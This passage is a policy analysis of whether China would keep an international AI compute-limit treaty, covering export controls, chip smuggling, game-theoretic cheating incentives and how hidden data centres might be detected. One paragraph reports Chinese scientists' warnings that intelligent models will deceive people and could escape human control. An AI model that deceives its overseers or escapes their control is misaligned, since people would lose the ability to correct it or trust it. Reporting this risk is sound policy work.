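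MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists earlier statements of this kind. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores, and offered to help write robust rules within the UN. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework as soon as possible, and the foreign ministry asked for a widely recognised safety framework in its Global AI Governance Action Plan.

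MIRI wants a treaty and chose statements that suggest China might want one too, but none of them includes an offer to cap compute or admit foreign inspectors. Xi's most specific commitment was a joint pledge with President Biden in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* calls the pledge terse but striking. Both leaders probably gave up little by making it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

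The Chinese proposals also have commercial and diplomatic uses. The United States' AI plan, published in July 2025, tied AI exports to political alignment, while China's plan promised cooperation with fewer conditions, according to Dinic (2025), in *U.S. and Chinese AI Strategies*. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* treats the two documents as part of a contest over who sets the world's rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi urged other leaders to keep technology open, and he and other Asian leaders have said that countries must share AI fairly, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Such rules would give China more access to AI, whereas a compute limit would restrict China along with everyone else.

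### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than aim for AGI. The "AI Plus" programme promotes it in manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. Chinese companies release many of their models for free, which spreads their use. Officials particularly emphasise robots, where China can draw on its manufacturing strength.

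If Chan is right, China might lose little from a cap on training, as long as it could keep using existing models. It would then have little reason to cheat. But the cap would restrict American companies far more than Chinese ones, so the United States would have a reason to refuse.

Some of the evidence points the other way. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, and the state is funding a chip programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so closely connected, and often so alike, that monitoring would expose military and economic secrets. An army that wanted to keep those secrets would oppose inspections even if no one in the government planned to build AGI.

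China's restraint may also result from scarcity. Chan attributes its emphasis on efficiency and applications both to official priorities and to a shortage of chips and capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government that stays out of a race because it expects to lose might enter once it had the chips. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that whether China races will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. If so, China's current priorities are weak evidence of how it would behave late in a long agreement.

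Outsiders know very little about what Chinese leaders say to one another about this, so they work mostly from speeches, plans and party documents. After a meeting of the Communist Party's central committee in July 2024, the official report called for monitoring AI safety and listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters. *The Economist* took this as Xi's clearest signal yet that he takes the worst warnings seriously, but that is a lot to infer from a short passage. Government plans are no easier to interpret, because a plan with many contributors can include all their aims without showing which would take priority if they conflicted. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says that officials from across the bureaucracy probably contributed to the State Council's AI plan.

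### Fear of losing control

Some prominent Chinese scientists fear that AI could escape human control. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expected the association to face substantial domestic challenges. Its existence shows that people with some standing can raise these risks, but they may still be unable to persuade Xi to stop a project he wanted.

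A ruling party has another reason to fear AI, because it could lose power at home long before AI threatened humanity. Fearon expects advanced AI to help small groups run campaigns that destroy trust and weaken governments. The Chinese Communist Party, which permits no organised opposition, might find that more alarming than an elected government would. The American and Chinese governments could both want to keep such tools away from private groups.

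But this fear is a reason for the Party to control AI inside China, which it could do without a treaty. The Party might even conclude that it needs the most powerful system for itself. Friedman writes that the Party sees AI as a way to strengthen state power and manage social stability, and that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to an international system that limited the Party's authority.

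Some of the measures used to enforce a compute limit would suit an authoritarian government. The critique of Plan A warns that its monitoring equipment would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost everything people do with AI. If the Chinese Communist Party wanted such surveillance anyway, it would gladly make its companies register their chips and open their records to Chinese officials, but it would object to giving American inspectors the same access.

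Even a government that fears AI can gain by breaking a compute limit, although supporters of a limit often hope that if both governments are afraid enough, each will comply for its own safety. Suppose each further step in AI capability is worth 2 to a government in economic benefits and another 3 in advantage over a rival that holds back. On the same scale, the danger to the government is 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, and so on. If both governments take a step together, the advantages cancel out and each gains only the 2, so they agree to stop after the second step because the danger of a third would exceed the benefit. A government that cheated while its rival held back would get the full 5 from each step and continue to the fifth.

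If both governments become twice as afraid, they count the danger as 2 at the first step and 4 at the second. They now agree to stop after the first step, and a cheating government would stop after the second, one step beyond the cap instead of three. Some temptation remains as long as the rival's restraint makes each step more valuable.

The temptation shrinks this much only if both governments are equally afraid. If Beijing accepted the lower cap only because Washington insisted, and was no more afraid than before, it would still be tempted to continue to the fifth step, which would now be four steps beyond the cap. Chinese warnings about AI are reassuring about compliance only to the extent that the leaders who would approve a covert project believe them, and outsiders cannot observe whether they do.

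### What each side could offer

One side can also offer the other benefits for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests making access to new chips, chip design tools and large cloud services conditional on meeting safety and security standards. Participants could also share some insights into AI capabilities and get early access to commercial products.

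Such benefits encourage compliance only if they stop when a government is caught cheating. In the repeated game with d = 0.9, an 11% yearly chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If each government also received a benefit worth 1 a year until it was caught cheating, a chance of about 7% would be enough. A single payment on signing would have no such effect, because a cheating government could keep it. Algorithms are also a poor reward for compliance, because no one can take them back.

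Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China, though it is unclear how much China would give up for them. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But experts cited by WFTV said the American restrictions of 16 November closed a loophole that had let China remotely rent access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Beijing may therefore still value Nvidia's best chips while having little interest in the H200.

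Offering chips in return for a promise to limit compute is also risky, because a government that left the agreement could use them to train the models it had promised not to build. Brundage mentions remote deactivation as a possible response, but says it would need careful design to protect privacy and security. Renting out computing power in American data centres would be safer for Washington because it could end the service at once, but a Chinese government that wants technological independence would value the service less for the same reason. Access to American AI models would have the same drawback for Beijing, and would let Chinese companies continue distilling them.

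In return, Beijing could offer minerals that American industry needs. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November 2026. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the spiral of new American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Both governments already use chips and minerals as bargaining tools in their trade dispute. If they also traded them in exchange for a compute limit, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt supplies even while both governments were complying with the limit.

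Status would be easier to provide. China wants a larger role in writing the rules for AI, and the MIRI draft would make it one of the two initial members of the governing council. If China helped found the council and inspectors then caught it cheating, it would lose some prestige. But the United States would have to join the council too, and the Trump administration has so far rejected global governance of AI.

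## Domestic chip production and dependence on foreign chips

The United States could punish a Chinese breach of a compute limit by withholding chips, but only while China needs them. For now it does. Chinese companies are involved in every stage of making AI chips, but they produce only a few per cent as much computing power each year as Nvidia does.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers prefer. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, a telecoms company that sells AI chips under the name Ascend. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that the newer Ascend 950 performs roughly half as well as an H100. Under its 2025 plans, Huawei would not release a chip better than Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, until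 the end of 2027. Huawei has since promised the first version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, for early 2027, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on remarks by Huawei's chairman.

Software is another weakness of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years. Huawei's chip division says this barrier has shrunk in the past 18 months.

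The next step is lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and Chinese factories can't get. These factories use an older technology, deep ultraviolet, and build up fine patterns in several steps. Huawei is also trying a method called LogicFolding, which it hopes will pack transistors as densely as a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports that Huawei already mass-produces a phone chip this way, with 53.5% more transistors in the same area. That figure comes from Huawei through state media, and a phone chip is much smaller and easier to make than an AI chip.

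Factories then turn the wafers into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in each chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's dies. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, is limited to the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month, though the Chinese designer Cambricon and Huawei's own phones compete for them. SMIC also gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and takes about eight months to deliver a finished Huawei Ascend chip, compared with the three TSMC would take, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei is building its own factories, which may eventually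 outproduce SMIC's comparable lines.

Memory is now the tightest constraint on China's production of AI chips. Chips for training need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and since December 2024 the US government has barred all three from selling it to China. China's most promising supplier is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory. It has sent samples of a recent type, HBM3E, to Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. But only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

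Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one chip. CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due at the end of 2026, that could handle about 30,000 units a month. The US government has made it harder for Chinese designers to use factories and packaging companies abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule requires foreign manufacturers to presume in more cases that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer is meant for a data centre and therefore needs a licence.

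### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output vary several-fold, partly because some are of dies, some of finished chips, and some only of planned production. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips shipped in 2025, many with dies that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of US controls. McGuire cites the same firm's estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips that year, owing to a memory shortage. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) repeats a Bloomberg report of Huawei's plans for 2026.

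| Source | Year | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire (all of China) | 2025 | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder | 2025 | 805,000 |
| Bloomberg, cited by IEEE ComSoc | 2026 | 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire, central assumption | 2026 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high assumption | 2026 | 2 million |

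Cambricon was aiming for another 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

The estimates agree much more closely on China's share of computing power. McGuire puts Huawei's output in 2026 at under 3% of Nvidia's on his central assumption and about 4% on his high one. Epoch AI's figure is also under 4%. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress expected China as a whole to make 1 to 2% as much as the United States. McGuire and the Institute for Progress both oppose selling China advanced chips, and low Chinese output helps their case, but McGuire deliberately chose a high assumption that favours Huawei. Huawei says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, which is consistent with these estimates because Nvidia sells so little there.

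### What self-sufficiency does to the incentive to cheat

Many people predict that China would comply less readily as its chips improved, because a country that makes its own chips has less to lose if it is caught breaking the limits.

| | Complies with the limit | Cheats and is caught |
|---|---|---|
| State that depends on imported chips | Accepts the limit and keeps its supply | Returns to the race without new chips |
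| State that makes its own chips | Accepts the limit and needs no supplier | Returns to the race with its factories running |

In the repeated game, an 11% yearly chance of detection was enough to deter cheating when an open race was worth 1 a year. Suppose instead that the race is worth 0 to a state that loses its chip imports and 2 to a state with its own chip factories. A 7% chance of detection is then enough to deter the dependent state, while deterring the self-sufficient one takes a 22% chance.

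How much China would gain from an AI race depends on how its chips compare with America's, and they are falling further behind. McGuire calculates that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. A race without compute limits could therefore become less attractive to Beijing even as its chips improve.

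Better chips would still make cheating more tempting. American developers would be holding back under a limit, so a covert project would depend on China's absolute computing power. If better chips raised the value of cheating from 5 to 7 while the value of the race stayed at 0, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 7% to 15%. The prediction may be right about the direction, but partly for a different reason, since China could do more in secret whether or not it minded losing its chip imports.

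Domestic factories would also make Chinese chips harder to count. When Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix supply the parts, outsiders can get a rough total from the companies' sales records. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for a treaty and describes the global supply chain as narrow, relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. But those suppliers' sales records don't cover what SMIC and CXMT make for Huawei. In March 2026, for example, Huawei launched a card with 112 gigabytes of HBM and has not disclosed who makes the memory.

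Even a small undercount of chips would matter. An Ascend 910C has 60% of the performance of an H100, so 600,000 of them equal about 360,000 H100s. If 1% of the chips went unrecorded, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size the MIRI draft bans, in under a week. Inspectors could prevent this by counting dies and memory at the few Chinese factories that make either. But they would need Beijing's permission to enter, which they don't need to read a Taiwanese company's sales records.

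Self-sufficiency could also make an agreement easier to reach. If China had its own advanced factories, it could accept a cap without depending permanently on American suppliers. It could also offer to slow production or open its factories to inspection in return for American restraint, much as the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over missiles that both already had. The United States would have more reason to accept, since it could no longer hold China back on its own.

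Chinese self-sufficiency may therefore make a limit easier to sign and harder to enforce.

### The chips that Beijing kept out

Nobody can test the prediction directly, because no international limit on AI compute exists. What happened with Nvidia's H200 gives some indication of how much Beijing fears losing American chips.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

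Opponents of selling H200s to China had expected it to buy as many as it could. McGuire calculated that buying three million in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power for 2026 from 21–49 times China's to 1.2–6.7 times.

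Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reports cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

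An H200 contains the same processor as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about 1.7 times the processing power of all the 910Cs that Huawei planned to make that year. China kept those chips out even though, by the reasoning in the table, it still depends on foreign chips and should fear losing them.

McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a ploy to get better ones. But Beijing also refused most of the H200s, which are about six times as powerful. It may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but it may also have cared more about building a Chinese chip industry than about the computing power it lost. If building the industry mattered more, threatening to cut off chips would do little to enforce a compute limit.

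### Renting chips abroad

Beijing could more easily refuse H200s because Chinese companies were renting better chips abroad. Tan (2026) describes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, while Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. These arrangements were legal. American controls covered the shipment of chips, and the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was a service the controls did not cover, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

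Under a US rule of 16 November 2026, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or owned by a Chinese parent company. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

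The rule is a poor substitute for a compute limit because a Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s without a licence. Running at half their peak speed, those chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit in about a month.

The rule may also have deprived Washington of the power to cut off Chinese customers who rent computing power, and of some information about them. Tan notes that rentals may let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, though he leaves open how valuable that is. An agreement could allow rentals again if the provider reported large training runs to both governments.

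### Bargaining power or a lesson in self-reliance

Tan gives the best evidence that export controls give Washington bargaining power. In 2025 the United States kept its access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending newly expanded controls. Tan also argues that blocking rentals would make Beijing value licensed chips more. He expects Washington to need some control over rentals eventually, but warns that it can use this leverage only once and that doing so could speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule.

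The opposing argument is that Beijing learned from export controls not to rely on a supplier that could stop selling at any time. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls gave the United States time but also promoted a Chinese chip industry free of Western influence. According to ServerNews, Chinese officials began pushing companies towards domestic chips after the H20 ban in 2025, and the permission to sell H200s came too late to reverse this. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, concedes that Chinese chips are slower but says that their supply is guaranteed. Xu benefits if customers believe this, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that officials agree with him.

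The Institute for Progress doubts that selling chips would have prevented any of this, since Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, which also opposes looser controls, describes a two-track policy in which Chinese companies get American computing power where they can while the state builds a domestic replacement. On this view, American sales fill the gap until the replacement is ready. Just Security compares AI chips to generators, because the manufacturer cannot control how a buyer uses the power.

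It is hard to tell how much of China's drive for self-sufficiency US export controls caused. But Beijing did not ease its own restrictions when Washington eased the controls in December 2025, so Washington probably can't quickly restore China's dependence on US chips by offering more of them.

Controls meant to keep China behind are of little use for enforcing a treaty. McGuire and the Institute for Progress want Washington to withhold chips regardless of how China behaves, and after November 2026 China can buy or rent very little that the United States could threaten to cut off under a treaty. To use supply as leverage, the United States would first have to sell China chips, or the memory and machines needed to make them.

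### Autocracies that import nearly everything

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are monarchies with plenty of money for data centres but no advanced chip factories. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised one state-backed company in each country, G42 and Humain, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met American security and reporting requirements. By McGuire's count, the Emirati share alone had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

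The November 2026 rule attaches conditions to the chips it covers, wherever they go. A Gulf data centre that wanted to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company would need an American licence, even if it had bought the chips for another purpose. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and to treat its refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Washington has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

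These conditions resemble the lighter parts of a compute limit, such as reporting large clusters and their users. The Gulf monarchies have reason to comply because they want the next generation of chips, and their lack of elections hardly affects that. Their example suggests that an autocracy will accept intrusive terms if it can't get what it wants any other way. It is weaker evidence about China, which can make some chips itself and has been willing to go without others.

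Even the Gulf states' dependence on foreign chips has limits, since installed chips keep working after deliveries stop. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique of a Biden-era rule that Washington has since rescinded, called it naive to expect wealthy importers to accept permanent subordination, and predicted that some might build their own supply. China can't yet offer them much of an alternative. Xu has no plans for large exports because Huawei can't meet demand at home. If that changed, a Gulf ruler who had lost American chips for breaking a compute limit could turn to Huawei, unless China had also signed the limit and was willing to refuse the sale.

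## Undeclared chips and hidden data centres

A government that had signed a compute limit could break it by hiding some of its chips from the other parties. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large projects are detectable because they need so much equipment. Scher (2026), however, thinks in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that secret AI research would be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous ingredients are chips and data centres, and researchers need relatively few of them.

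### Where undeclared chips would come from

The simplest way to hide chips is to leave them out of the first declaration. A government could prepare during negotiations by buying chips through ordinary companies and keeping poor records, which would break no promise before the treaty took effect. Sales records limit how much it could hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

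Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for the largest and most visible sites. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of *AI 2040*, say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures may be right, since the 99% is what an honest declaration would cover and the 15% is closer to what outsiders have confirmed without one.

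Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could declare their largest sites first: those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, then those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give intelligence agencies time to improve their searches, but it would also give a cheating government longer to empty its smaller sites. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once inspectors have catalogued the clusters, so their draft asks parties only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of individual chips.

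A government could also divert new chips between a declared factory and a declared data centre. It would need the factory managers' cooperation and false production figures. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes that inspectors follow every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, so a diversion would show up as a shortfall between one stage and the next. If that failed, the parties could halt production altogether.

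Low yields, like those at the memory maker CXMT, would make such gaps harder to spot in China. If a plant reported that 20% of its memory worked when 30% did, a third of its real output would be undeclared. Understating the share by the same ten points at a plant where 80% worked would hide only an eighth. Inspectors would therefore have to check the rejects as well as the finished chips.

A secret chip factory would avoid inspectors, but *How to Catch a GPU* considers one infeasible for frontier chips today, and probably for some years, because such factories are too large and complex. It would also need skilled staff whose absence others would notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggests tracking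 these experts and looking for a covert project's spending. China has an advantage because it already has chip engineers and factories. But even a secret factory for simpler chips would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### The smuggling record

The last source of undeclared chips is smuggling, the only one with a substantial track record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and roughly what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

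Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, and found almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed servers on to China. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI also assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling had been discovered, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at about 530,000. It then estimated how many dealers there were in China and how much each sold, and got about 700,000. The two results are close, but each has a wide range, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

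Chip smuggling grew quickly after the United States tightened its controls. Allen testified to the US House of Representatives in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023. By mid-2024 journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, had estimated that in the best case for smugglers about 4% of AI chips made worldwide in 2025 could reach China illegally. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

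All this trade broke American export law, not a treaty that China had signed, and selling the chips is legal inside China. The record is therefore an uncertain guide to smuggling under a treaty. Beijing would then have a duty to shut down the dealers, and its police could probably do so if the government wanted. But outsiders know so much about the trade because these dealers advertise for customers and talk to reporters. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such intermediaries. A government buying for its own secret project would not need to advertise. The project might still be discovered through its suppliers, since catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. The discovery would come late, but perhaps still in time if the project needed many years.

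### What satellites and power meters can find

A government needs a data centre to run its undeclared chips. Satellites are the most useful tool for finding it, because other states can use them without that government's permission. Arms control treaties from the first SALT agreement to New START, the last major US–Russian nuclear treaty, banned the parties from interfering with this kind of monitoring.

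*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes how analysts look for very large halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images did not always match what companies had announced. But satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building or how many. FAS concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centres with no clear sign of their purpose.

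Cooling is the best clue to smaller data centres. The table gives each site's description from *How to Catch a GPU* and the time the site would need to finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit. The times assume that chips run at half their peak speed.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | 2 days |
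| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months |

Satellite detection of data centres seems reliable above about 10 MW, but the evidence comes from one small study of an image-classification program. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, and they would need to, because the draft's rule on clusters starts at 16 chips, while a 10 MW data centre holds roughly 10,000.

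A compute limit requires inspectors to watch declared chips, track new ones and find hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden sites fails first as dangerous projects need less compute. Inspectors can watch chips at known locations almost as easily when projects are smaller, but a smaller hidden data centre is harder to distinguish from nearby buildings.

Electricity use has the same weakness. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW day and night, whereas demand from most commercial buildings falls when people go home. One estimate, which probably misses some Chinese sites, puts the number of data centres that large at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But there may be 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, along with millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power. Investigators would also need the electricity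 company's records. These could help Beijing find a cluster that a Chinese firm had hidden from it, but they would be poor evidence against Beijing itself, which could alter or withhold them.

Researchers miss some data centres even in the United States, where they can use local news and public permits. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that it misses obscure sites and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant AI compute. A 100 MW site could run about 100,000 H100s. Outsiders would have less local reporting to use in China, so they would depend more on satellites and spies.

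None of these limits accounts for deliberate concealment. If a government did hide its sites, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A government could divide a large project among many small sites, but each would need its own building, power supply and staff. If it split 500,000 chips among fifty sites, and other countries had an independent 2% chance each year of finding each site, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one within a year, which would be enough to prove a violation.

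### People who might talk

People working on a hidden project could reveal activity that satellites cannot detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of six largely independent ways to check compliance. All three need little new technology, so governments could start using them sooner than monitoring devices built into chips. But it is unclear how well they would work, since whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie.

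For example, suppose 500 people know enough to expose a project, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them talks that year is 39%. If fear of the police makes each person ten times less likely to talk, it falls to 5%, less than half the 11% that was enough to deter cheating in the repeated game. With 5,000 equally frightened people, the chance would again be 39%. A police state therefore gains most from fear when it keeps its projects small.

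Scher suggests secure and anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. All three are harder to use in a police state. The state may be watching the channel, and asylum can protect a family only after it has left the country. An informant who stayed in the country could hardly spend a large reward without attracting attention.

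Interviews may also be unreliable in an autocracy. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors, but in an autocracy the researcher would know that the overseer works for the government under suspicion. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, but this right is little use if the staff expect to be punished for answering truthfully. The convention also lets parties demand an inspection of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no party has ever done so.

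Better lie detectors could make frightened witnesses more useful, because even a dishonest answer might reveal something. Scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening, and a device that worked would also be very valuable to secret police. *Plan A*, a list of open research questions from the AI Futures Project, calls for faster work on lie detectors, on the condition that no single government can capture the technology.

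Human sources would still be of some use against a dictatorship. Foreign intelligence services can recruit officials with a grievance or intercept officials' conversations, and defectors have exposed secret weapons programmes before. Scher also suggests that leaders publicly declare that working on a covert AI project is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. This would be easy in a democracy, but in a party that demands obedience it would give subordinates an excuse to refuse orders. A Chinese leader who repeated it at every level of the party would therefore be taking some risk, which would give foreigners more reason to believe him.

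### How much could stay hidden

A researcher at MIRI has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under an agreement like the institute's draft. In one branch of *AI 2040*, a covert project has about 500,000 in early 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the half that the scenario expects to be used for AI research.

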